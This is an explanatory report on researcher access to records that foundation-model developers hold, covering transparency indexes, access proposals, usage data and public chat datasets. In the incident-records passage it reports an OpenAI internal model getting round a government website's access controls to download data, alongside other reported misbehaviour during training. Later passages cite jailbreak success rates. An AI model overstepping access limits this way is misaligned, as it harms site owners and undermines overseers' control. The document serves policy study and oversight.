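# Researcher access to data from deployed foundation models: what developers must disclose, and when

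## What developers hold and what outsiders can see

A foundation model is a large AI model that can do many tasks and underlies many products; EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Well-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company that builds and runs such a model has records of the material the model learned from, how it did in tests, what people typed into it, and which failures the company's staff caught. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and public institutes see little of this unless the company chooses to share it or a law requires it to.

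Anyone can question a released model and study its answers, and researchers have learned a good deal that way. But they see only the answers to their own prompts, which don't show whether the training data contained a test that the model later passed, or how many teenagers ask the model for diet advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, reports that outsiders know little about how companies develop, test and deploy the most advanced models, especially systems that companies use only in-house. It also accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets.

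### Five kinds of record

Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the proportion drawn from each, as Islam and Zaman (2026) describe in *What Carries Forward?* Researchers need such records above all to find out whether a model's training data included the questions of a test. If it did, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages from its training data, which proves that the passages were there. Failing to do so proves very little, so researchers must search the data itself to rule out overlap with a test. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that none of the 13 companies they assessed adequately disclosed this overlap.

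Evaluation records are the prompts, outputs, scores, methods and internal reports behind a developer's claims about its model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The number is accuracy on part of a smaller set called MATH-500, and it comes from an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles. A different subset or scoring rule could have given a different number. But outsiders can trace a claim only through published information. Without the developer's own evaluation records, they can't tell whether it ran the test five times and reported the best run, or dropped a test that went badly.

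Usage logs are stored records of what users typed and what the model answered or did. One entry might show somebody describing chest pain, getting a reassuring answer and asking nothing further. Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, list questions that were still open in 2025, including what people use these systems for and which harms are most common or most severe. A survey can give a rough picture of use, but it is a poor tool for studying harms because people who got a wrong answer often do not know that it was wrong. Researchers were already arguing for access to usage data in 2024.

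Metadata covers facts about a record rather than its content, such as the time, the model version, whether the model refused and whether a policy filter flagged the exchange. If a chatbot's medical answers get worse in March, researchers can see the decline in the text of the logs, but only with the version label on each answer can they determine whether the company switched models around then. Such labels can be inconsistent even in public sources. Reuel and colleagues point out that one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", depending on who reports the result.

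Incident records document cases in which a model did something its developer had not authorised, or in which somebody used it to cause harm. OpenAI keeps a public page of unauthorised actions by its models, which listed 19 cases by mid-October 2026. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported that in one of these cases an internal model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. OpenAI added this case and three others from June in the same week, and had not known of three of the four until August or September. How long a failure goes unnoticed depends on the company as well as the model, so outsiders cannot determine it by testing the model.

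### From training to retirement

Some of these records exist for only part of a model's life. "Release" here means the moment when a developer makes a model available to users outside the company.

| Stage | What the developer does | Records that appear |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Builds the model and tests early versions | Training data, notes and code on how staff filtered it, first evaluation records, incidents during training |
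| Internal use | Lets its own staff and systems use the model, often before release | Internal usage logs with their metadata, fuller evaluation records, further incidents |
| Release | Opens the model to outside users | Published test results, terms of use, in some places a public summary of the training data |
| Use by the public | Serves customers and updates the model | Usage logs on a large scale, user feedback, policy violations, cases of misuse |
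| Retirement | Withdraws the model | Few new records; old ones last as long as the company keeps them |

The boundaries between stages are unclear in practice. Google told the index team that it may test a model internally, then with trusted testers outside the company, then open it to a small part of its user base, and later phase in countries and languages. A researcher who asks for data "from before release" would have to say which of these steps they mean. Seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored disclose their release stages.

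Incident records can start before a model is deployed. OpenAI published six cases on 16 September 2026, all of which arose during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. An incident is recorded only if a person or a monitoring system notices it. In October OpenAI said that it had extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all evaluation traffic and all reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, so some of that traffic was presumably unmonitored before. The number of incidents an outsider sees therefore depends on how much misbehaviour the developer detects as well as how much occurs.

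Retirement gets the least attention of the five stages. Once a company withdraws a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it never published, nobody outside the company can test it again. Researchers who want to check an old finding then depend on logs that the company may have deleted. Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, publish no protocol for model versions. Users have good reasons to want their data deleted, but Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others do not explain in their privacy policies whether a deletion request also removes a user's data from the training corpus.

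### Forms of access

The simplest form of access is publication. Anyone can download the material without asking permission, and other researchers can check the work. But the company cannot take the material back, which is a serious drawback when the records contain private conversations or trade secrets. Most of the alternatives are forms of structured access, in which the researcher works under set conditions and does not get a copy of the data.

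A controlled interface lets researchers send requests to a company's system within limits that the company sets. A familiar example is the programming interface that developers pay to use a model through. Five of the 13 companies in the index (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclose that they give outside researchers free credits for this interface. The credits make it cheaper to test a model, but they don't give researchers access to the company's records. A company could build a similar interface to its usage logs that returns counts but blocks requests for individual conversations.

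In a secure room or on a locked-down remote computer, researchers analyse the records directly and take out only the results that a reviewer has cleared. Statistical offices have long handled tax and health records this way. Researchers can follow up something odd in the data, but this involves travel, waiting and a veto over what they take out.

When a company runs queries on a researcher's behalf, it needs to trust the researcher less, but the researcher needs to trust the company more. The researcher writes a question or some code, the company's staff run it on the logs, and the researcher gets totals back without seeing any conversations. The researcher has no direct way to check that the company ran the query on the full logs, or that an automatic classifier labelled the conversations sensibly.

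Outside evaluators get the most access through embedded assessments, in which they work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. A few developers have allowed this. Before that, evaluators received little information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes training data, source code, logs and internal documents as "outside-the-box" access, and reports that evaluators had rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation on how a company trained and deployed its model. Companies that showed evaluators a model's written reasoning tended to do so for a short time or through a fixed set of examples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a proposal from the same month, would at its highest level of access give evaluators a detailed breakdown of the datasets, plus full internal evaluation reports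 and transcripts. It describes that level as experimental.

### The public, the regulator and the researcher

A company can disclose a great deal without helping researchers, because the information may go only to a regulator. For example, incident reports under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI go to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It otherwise requires little public disclosure, in the judgement of Wan and colleagues, although the code encourages companies to consider publishing more of what they document.

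Information can also reach the public in a form that researchers can do little with, as happened earlier with social media companies. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, recounts how Google began publishing figures on governments' requests to remove content in 2010, and how more than 60 companies were producing such reports by 2015. The companies chose their own measures, so readers could not compare the reports, and they rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the figures. New voluntary reporting by the large platforms fell steeply after 2021.

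The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, by contrast requires the largest platforms to serve all three audiences by publishing reports in a set format, submitting to audits and sharing data with outside researchers. Even the public reports can be revealing. In the first round, the platform X reported more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Bulgarian, Polish and several others. From January 2027, ChatGPT's new status under this law is due to give vetted researchers, those approved by a national regulator, a right to request its non-public data.

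The law has covered foundation models themselves less thoroughly. Bommasani and colleagues compared six major government policies with a list of 100 things that a developer might disclose, and found that 57 of them appeared in none of the policies. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure over public disclosure. A regulator might well act on good private information, but academics cannot use it to test a company's claims if only the regulator can see it.

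### What companies disclose now

The best measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. Companies are scored on 100 yes-or-no indicators and get one point for each on which they disclose enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens downstream, including usage, monitoring and policies.

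The index team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team gathered public information itself, with an AI agent searching in parallel. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then gave the companies a chance to respond. They corrected the record or released new information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

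The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies scored lowest on the properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact on the world. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Companies earned 69% for the release process, where they can easily earn points by publishing terms of use and change logs.

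Some of the fall from 58 surely reflects changes in measurement rather than a real decline in transparency. The Stanford CRFM team rewrote the index for 2025 and made several items stricter; 55 of the 100 indicators are new and only nine stayed the same. The set of companies also changed. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as those whose information the team has to find itself, and the share of companies willing to write one fell from 74% to 30%, according to the team's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A low score can therefore partly reflect the lack of a company-written report.

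Some of the decline is still clear. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training corpus in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Seven of the nine companies that the team scored in both years lost points, including Mistral (37), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14). IBM and Writer gained points.

No later edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but Islam and Zaman applied 24 of its indicators to 41 models or groups of models from 17 families, with a cut-off at the end of August 2026. Their comparison over time is cleaner because they held the criteria fixed. Across 24 pairs of consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure about training fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. A higher total can hide losses. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 but lost two items about data, and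 none of the later Llama reports matches the breakdown by named source that Meta gave for Llama 1. The study covers only models whose weights anyone can download, so it provides no direct evidence about the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

It does show that open weights and open data are different things. Models with open weights alone met 5.19 of the 24 criteria on average, while those whose developers also released substantial code and data resources met 16.07. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of its data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Results were better on a less demanding test, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. It assessed 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation criteria, and they earned 64% of the points on average. The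 Swiss model Apertus, which its developers designed with the Act in mind, scored highest.

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about protecting its competitive position and intellectual property. Google argued that details of training data could help someone poison it, and that figures on computing power could help competitors reverse-engineer its methods. These concerns are real, and copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about data, but none of this explains why IBM earned every point on data and computing while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to companies' choices. They also note that firms selling mainly to businesses disclose more, perhaps because business customers take on some of a model's risk and ask harder questions.

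High scores on usage also need careful interpretation, because since 2025 a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, which score far above most others on usage data, both say they lack key information on how their business customers use the models. Their scores seem to reflect candour about these gaps at least as much as numbers that a researcher could analyse.

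Test results are the only records that companies publish freely, and 12 of the 13 disclose how capable their models are. Only four reported risk evaluations at release, and only two published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the capability tests. Reuel and colleagues assembled about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models and found the same problem on a larger scale. Of the results they checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

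A 2026 report from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large AI companies founded in 2016, covers only what happens after release. It reviews 13 organisations, nine of which are also in the index. The other four are the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI, and three of those had turned down or ignored the index team's request. Partnership on AI could include them because it worked from more than 150 published papers, articles, websites and reports. It rated progress on four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on social impact, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The review divided these into 19 narrower processes (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

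The leading companies made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three practices. The rest lagged on incident reports, with "limited" progress. The summary rates their progress on usage information inconsistently, as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. These ratings measure change over a year, so a company could make moderate progress and still disclose very little.

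The findings on content are more useful than the ratings. The public has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Companies also put more effort into collecting feedback on security flaws than on broader safety concerns. Partnership on AI also concludes that companies which host their own models can track why and how people use them without compromising privacy. If that is right, privacy alone does not justify withholding all information about usage, though it may still be a good reason not to publish the conversations themselves.

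## Early proposals for researcher access, 2023 to 2024

Many of the arguments for opening these records to researchers date from a period of about eighteen months that began in April 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how the government should hold AI companies to account. By the autumn of 2024, a civil liberties group and two Mozilla-backed researchers had worked out in more detail what outsiders might see and who should decide.

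### The US accountability report

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. One, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published (Stanford HAI, 2023), came from five researchers at Stanford and Princeton. They asked the government to require every model developer to set up a programme for outside researchers. The public had no access to some models, such as Google's Flamingo, and the researchers thought this unacceptable for a technology that can power products with hundreds of millions of users.

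They expected companies to resist on grounds of intellectual property and competition, so they suggested looking into sandboxes (contained test environments) or access through the developer, with its consent. Requiring consent is a large concession, because a company would have to run a programme but could still turn down any project it disliked. The recommendation also covered only access to models for testing, not access to usage logs.

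*Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), by the AI policy working group AIPGWG, urged the government to scrutinise contract terms that forbid audits and to give access to qualified researchers who meet certain conditions. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, pointed in its own comment to the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. The center argued that auditors cannot judge what a thief could do with a stolen model unless they have the same access the thief would have.

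NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) says that how much access a researcher needs depends on the research question. Someone who suspects an application of unlawful discrimination may need only its inputs and outputs, while a study of how criminals could misuse an advanced model may need much more.

NTIA gave two reasons for vetting researchers before giving them access. One was privacy, because checking a lending system for discrimination might require personal data about loan applicants. The other was security, because outsiders could expose a company's trade secrets or the controls it uses to prevent misuse. The agency concluded that somebody should vet researchers before they reach certain components, monitor and limit what they do there, and set rules on when and how companies share sensitive information. It did not say who should do the vetting, which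 became the main subject of the Mozilla-backed report.

The agency's recommendations were much weaker than the Stanford mandate. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) called for federal support for "appropriate access", subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. It also recommended that the government fund research into tools that let evaluators examine parts of a system without exposing sensitive data. Its firmest proposal was to require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, in certain cases both before and after release, but it acknowledged that the auditing profession might be too immature for the government to require audits of every high-risk system.

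Some critics considered even this too much regulation. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the policy analyst Hodan Omaar objected that companies would end up hiring auditors and lawyers instead of engineers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt faster.

In practice, access in the US has remained voluntary. Goodman had presented the recommendations as a natural follow-on to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). The federal government has not taken up the Stanford mandate. Several developers run their own access programmes, mostly offering free credits for testing, and a few have agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. Those agreements roughly match the Alignment Research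 Center's idea, but without the legal force that bank supervisors have.

### The use case information gap

The comments to NTIA dealt mainly with testing. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Nicholas (2024) argued that better testing would still leave much unknown. Testers can show that a model could give dangerous medical advice, but not whether it does so to ten people a month or to a million. Only usage logs hold that information, and Nicholas called its absence the "use case information gap".

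The gap matters to lawmakers because risk, as the US standards agency NIST defines it, combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. We can learn something from tests about how bad an outcome could be, but very little about how often it occurs. Intuition is a poor substitute for data on frequency. For example, the first research on cheating after ChatGPT's release found that high school students were cheating no more than before, although parents and teachers had feared a sharp rise.

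Nicholas's best example concerns elections. In early 2024, researchers at the AI Democracy Projects found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, including incorrect polling places. Shortly afterwards, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world. This may have kept voters from being misled, or cut many of them off from a useful source of political information. People outside Google couldn't tell which effect was larger because they didn't know how many people asked Gemini about elections or what they asked.

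Google could have used logs to count the questions people asked before the block and to have election officials check a sample of the answers. But logs would not show whether a voter Gemini turned away then found the official website or gave up.

Researchers might also find harms in logs that no tester thought to look for. When children began eating laundry detergent pods in a TikTok craze, journalists and health officials could see the videos and respond. If a chatbot recommended something equally strange in thousands of private conversations, the public might not find out for a long time.

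Nicholas read the privacy policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Copilot and Grok and found that all five services monitored use, so the companies had the data. But as of August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Public discussion of AI use could not replace those logs. Before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, it searched online forums for talk of harmful uses and found none, but this search could reveal little about what people were doing in private.

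### Three ways to share usage data

Nicholas set out three ways to close the gap: donations of data by users, transparency reports by companies, and direct access to logs.

**Data donation** means that users give researchers their own conversations. A company can support this by offering a download button or an interface through which users authorise a researcher to collect their conversations. Researchers can also work without the company's help by writing a browser extension that records what volunteers see on screen. Nicholas drew here on *Beyond red teaming*, an earlier essay from the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics that compared the shortage of data about chatbots to older disputes over social media.

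Donation's great strength is that users consent to share their data, but its main defect is that volunteers differ from other users, since they need some interest in research and often some technical skill. This is an especially serious problem for research on harm, because a fraudster is unlikely to install the extension, and a person who asks a chatbot about suicide may well leave that conversation out. Even a large donated sample can therefore give a poor estimate of how common misuse is.

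Each technical method also has difficulties. The company controls what data an interface provides, and it could release prompts without answers or only the last five conversations. Downloads give a fuller record, and EU and Californian law give users a right to them, but users may share far more with researchers than they meant to. Browser extensions break when a company redesigns its site, and they work badly for mobile apps.

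Extensions also carry legal risk. Facebook shut down a New York University project, the Ad Observer, in which volunteers donated the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited its terms of service and a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The project had its users' consent, open code and an independent privacy review. The commission replied that the settlement did not forbid the project.

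Researchers have adopted data donation more readily than companies have. WildChat, for example, offered people free use of OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. But the large developers do not appear to have built the "share your data with researchers" option that Nicholas proposed. The Center for Humane Technology, which runs a programme to measure AI's effects on thought, emotions and relationships, reports that almost every researcher it has asked has run into some version of the data problem.

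**Transparency reports** put users' privacy at less risk because the company publishes only totals. Nicholas described two ways to choose their contents. A company can ask outside experts what they need to know. Health officials, for example, might request the number of people who use a chatbot to diagnose a certain disease. Or the company can group its conversations by topic and report which groups are largest, which may reveal uses that no expert would have asked about.

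Both depend on how the company interprets its own logs. A count of questions about a disease would combine those from patients, curious readers, and people testing the chatbot after a news story. The company also chooses what to publish, so a report can turn into marketing. Nicholas thought this had already happened. Microsoft was the only signatory of the various government-backed AI commitments to have issued a report, and he found it was largely marketing language and statistics without context.

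Companies have adopted this proposal more widely than the other two. Several now publish studies of how people use their models. Nicholas wanted experts to ask the questions, but they have had a much smaller part in this.

**Direct access** would give researchers the most complete picture, because it avoids the skew in donated samples and doesn't depend on what the company chooses to report. It also poses the greatest danger to privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, their sex lives and their employers' secrets, and most never agreed to let strangers read those conversations. Companies also worry that researchers might find that a product works badly, and that a competitor who obtained the logs could cheaply train an imitation on them, as Vicuna's makers did with conversations that users had shared online.

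Nicholas suggested that researchers could work in a "clean room", like the secure rooms of statistical offices. The company could also add statistical noise to the data (differential privacy), or run queries on researchers' behalf. He pointed out that drug companies already share data from clinical trials, and utilities share records of electricity use. These precedents apply only partly to chats, which may have a name, an employer or a diagnosis anywhere in the text, whereas a meter reading is a number in a known column. Nicholas left open whether any of these methods protects privacy well enough.

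Anthropic has since come closest to trying this. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside teams, including the evaluation group METR, proposed their own questions to study with data on how people use Claude. Anthropic kept the raw data, ran the analyses on its own systems and reviewed every output before releasing it, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic found that the process was slow and took a lot of staff time, and says this makes it hard to expand.

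Nicholas wanted lawmakers to protect users who donate data and researchers who collect it with users' permission, and to assure companies that sharing data in good faith would not bring privacy charges. He also wanted them to encourage reports on high-risk uses such as health and finance. He mentioned that the EU might one day compel access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but he did not recommend that lawmakers make companies hand over logs. That is consistent with his doubts about privacy, though it means an unwilling company could still share nothing.

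### Six developers and their gatekeepers

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied the same problem from the researcher's side in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They read the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney, and interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. They updated the work that August.

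| What a researcher might need | What the six developers offered in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had brought in outside experts |
| Cheaper use of the programming interface | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection took applications |
| Stable model versions, so that others can repeat a test | Good practice at Google, but too little at most of the others |
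| An explicit legal promise to security researchers | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Training data | Nothing |
| Information on usage trends | Nothing |

Even the more generous offers had limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both donated credits to a US government pilot that allocates computing resources to researchers, but Anthropic's credits were not for research on model safety. Applicants to the companies' own programmes waited about four to six weeks for a decision, and the selection process was somewhat unclear.

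Harrington and Vermeulen objected most to companies choosing their own researchers. A developer that reads every research plan in advance can favour projects that match its priorities and pass over those that threaten its business. Inflection, for instance, sought outside testers in bioengineering because it considered that field high-risk. OpenAI acknowledged that the people who tested GPT-4 before release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and the UK. It later recruited more widely. An earlier study by Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped applicants get accepted.

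This evidence shows that companies could screen out unwelcome research and that their selections were narrow, but not that any company rejected a particular project because it feared the result. Such a case would be hard to document, because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason and companies have legitimate grounds for asking who wants access and why.

### An independent go-between

Harrington and Vermeulen proposed to move these decisions to an independent body. Researchers would apply to it, and its experts would vet them and their projects. The body could then award credits or authorise access to an unreleased model, data or internal documents. The researcher would work through a special interface, a sandbox or a system for submitting queries.

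They described the nonprofit OpenMined's version of the query system. The researcher writes code against a mock AI system with mock data. The developer then runs the finished code on the real system, and the researcher downloads the results.

The body reviewing researchers' applications could have more or less power. In a 2022 proposal by Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford, a review board would recommend the best applications, but the developer could still reject them. Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that developers' goodwill would be enough. Several companies had promised the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to their models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without providing that access. University researchers could presumably rely on such promises even less than a government institute could.

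Harrington and Vermeulen therefore suggested that a legal mandate, enforced by a regulator, might be necessary. They took the EU's Digital Services Act as a model because it lets a platform refuse an approved request only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The independent body could advise the regulator on the scientific merits of each project, but it would need experts in many fields, who are in short supply. Harrington and Vermeulen left the rules on confidentiality and publication to a later consultation.

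They also recognised that a company might connect a special interface to a slightly different model from the one the public uses. So they advised researchers who want to test a released product to use the public version.

No such programme seems to exist yet for foundation models in general. The EU's scheme for vetted researchers will come closest once it reaches ChatGPT. Anthropic's pilot let outsiders choose questions but had no comparable independent authority over the data.

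### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a model without the developer's invitation can look like an attack. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, researchers have to ask it, which usually breaks the terms of service. Midjourney closed the accounts of several researchers who were checking whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and did not refund them.

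Legal action is a less certain risk. The main US anti-hacking law forbids people from exceeding their authorised access to a computer, but the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of that phrase in 2021. Harrington and Vermeulen thought one could argue that a researcher who only prompts a model through a valid account breaks a contract but not the hacking law. Few academics can afford to test that argument in court.

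A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. All three sets of proposals supported some form of protection. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour in an open letter. Longpre and colleagues suggested that researchers register their plans in advance, so that a company can check a flagged account against the plan before closing it.

Companies have adopted this only in part. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Some rewarded people who reported security flaws, but research on harmful outputs had much weaker protection. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that the terms were still inconsistent and sometimes vague a year later, and that researchers could miss changes to them.

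### Does transparency change what companies do?

All these proposals assume that once outsiders know more, companies will behave better or governments will make them. Nicholas took the objections to this assumption seriously. Scholars of transparency have argued that disclosure often achieves little because the people who receive the information have no power to act on it. Companies can use disclosure for their own purposes, or to draw attention to minor problems and away from major ones. Disclosure can also shift the work of oversight onto watchdog groups with little money. Opponents of regulation can even use some disclosure rules to take up government staff's time.

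Nicholas replied that usage data would avoid many of these traps because lawmakers were writing AI rules and could use the evidence, researchers were fairly well funded, and the data had a definite purpose, which was to show policymakers which harms to address first. Goodman's report similarly treats disclosure and access as inputs to evaluation, which must then lead to consequences through regulation, liability or the market.

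The reply is sound but limited, and much of it depends on the politics of 2024. The federal government has since revoked its main AI order, so it is less likely to use evidence about which rules to write, though state legislatures and the EU still may. A clear purpose also doesn't stop a company from publishing only flattering figures, as Nicholas's own criticism of Microsoft's report shows.

Social media offers some evidence for both sides. The Ad Observer gave journalists useful material about political advertising on Facebook, and Facebook responded by shutting it down. The dispute prompted several bills in Congress to protect such research, while the EU made researcher access a legal duty. The publicity did not make Facebook more open, but it helped persuade lawmakers that voluntary access was not enough.

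## Public datasets of real conversations

Because companies refused to share their logs, some academics collected conversations themselves. They put free chatbots online and published the conversations people had with them. The two best-known collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each hold about a million.

### How the two collections came about

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first of these datasets to appear, contains conversations from a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two models' answers to the same question. They did not have to register, and they agreed to publication by accepting the site's terms of use. The team tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, but deliberately kept unsafe ones so that others could study them. It also included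 the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for categories such as hate and violence.

The WildChat team offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In exchange, users accepted an agreement that set out how the team would collect, use and share their chats.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat, one-million version |
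|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Share in English | 78% | 46% |
| Models | 25, mostly with open weights | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Consent | Terms of use | Specific agreement to share data |
| Data about the user | None | Country, state and hashed IP address |
| Cleaning | Removal of conversations with personal information, as far as the team could find them | Automatic removal of personal details from the text |

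WildChat includes hashed IP addresses. Hashing turns an IP address, which identifies an internet connection, into a fixed code, so researchers can tell that two conversations probably came from the same person without seeing the address itself. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people form habits with chatbots, used WildChat for this reason and describes the metadata in LMSYS-Chat-1M as limited.

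LMSYS-Chat-1M contains little about the commercial chatbots that most people use. Almost half of its conversations are with one version of Vicuna, an open chatbot that the group that collected the data built and made the default on its site. Only 7,304 are with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are valuable on their own because researchers can have any other model answer them. *WildChat-50m* did this with WildChat's prompts, adding answers from more than 50 open-weight models. The method works well for comparing models, but it can't show how the original user would have reacted to the new answer.

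WildChat has since grown into WildChat-4.8M, which runs to the end of July 2025. A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, instead gathers conversations that people have made public through the "share" links of nine chatbot platforms. It had 244,484 conversations in September 2026. Its maintainers put the lag between public datasets and live traffic at six to twelve months, which is long given that companies replace their models several times a year.

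### Who used the free chatbots

Most visitors to the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, according to Zheng and colleagues. Programming questions dominate the dataset, and some clusters of near-identical prompts appear to come from scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the 777,453 English conversations it analysed as evaluation sessions in which people probe the models, often starting with adversarial or explicit prompts.

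WildChat attracted different but equally unusual users. They could request erotica or try to break a model's rules without risking an OpenAI account. Writing stories was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but explaining things was the most common in a sample with only one conversation per hashed address. A fairly small number of heavy users must therefore have requested a large share of the stories.

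The best check on WildChat is *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares it with Microsoft's internal logs of Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. By the end of the study periods in 2024, users asked the model to generate text in 55.3% of WildChat conversations, compared with 11.6% on Copilot. Simple factual questions made up 16.6% on WildChat and 49.2% on Copilot. Some of this gap must be due to the search engine, so Copilot's users are not typical of everyone either. But WildChat's users as a whole resembled Copilot's most active users, which suggests that WildChat overrepresents skilled and frequent users.

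Collecting more data did not fix this. The later part of WildChat-4.8M has huge spikes in traffic from what look like automated jobs that submit the same template over and over to translate text or pick names out of it. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore left out everything from September 2024 onwards in their main analysis.

Researchers cannot use LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat to determine how common a harm is among ordinary users. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but those conversations came from people testing chatbots in 2023, and the tool missed a good deal of harmful content. Outsiders also could not measure precisely how unusual WildChat was. Two researchers later did so using their access to Microsoft's private logs.

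### What researchers learned from them

The datasets are much better at showing what can happen than how often it happens. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged. They built a test of 110 messages and trained a small model on examples from the dataset to flag harmful messages. Given one worked example, the small model scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as GPT-4 at 0.69. OpenAI's newest moderation tool scored 0.36, but the test was bound to be hard for it because an earlier version of the tool had missed most of the messages.

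They also collected 50 real attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) and tried them on several models. The attempts worked 16% of the time on Meta's Llama 2 chat model, 18% on Claude 2, 34% on GPT-4 and 74% on Alpaca, an open model without safety training. Nicholas notes that when WildChat's users tried a jailbreak prompt that was already circulating publicly, it worked about 70% of the time. All these models are long out of date, but the prompts are still useful for testing.

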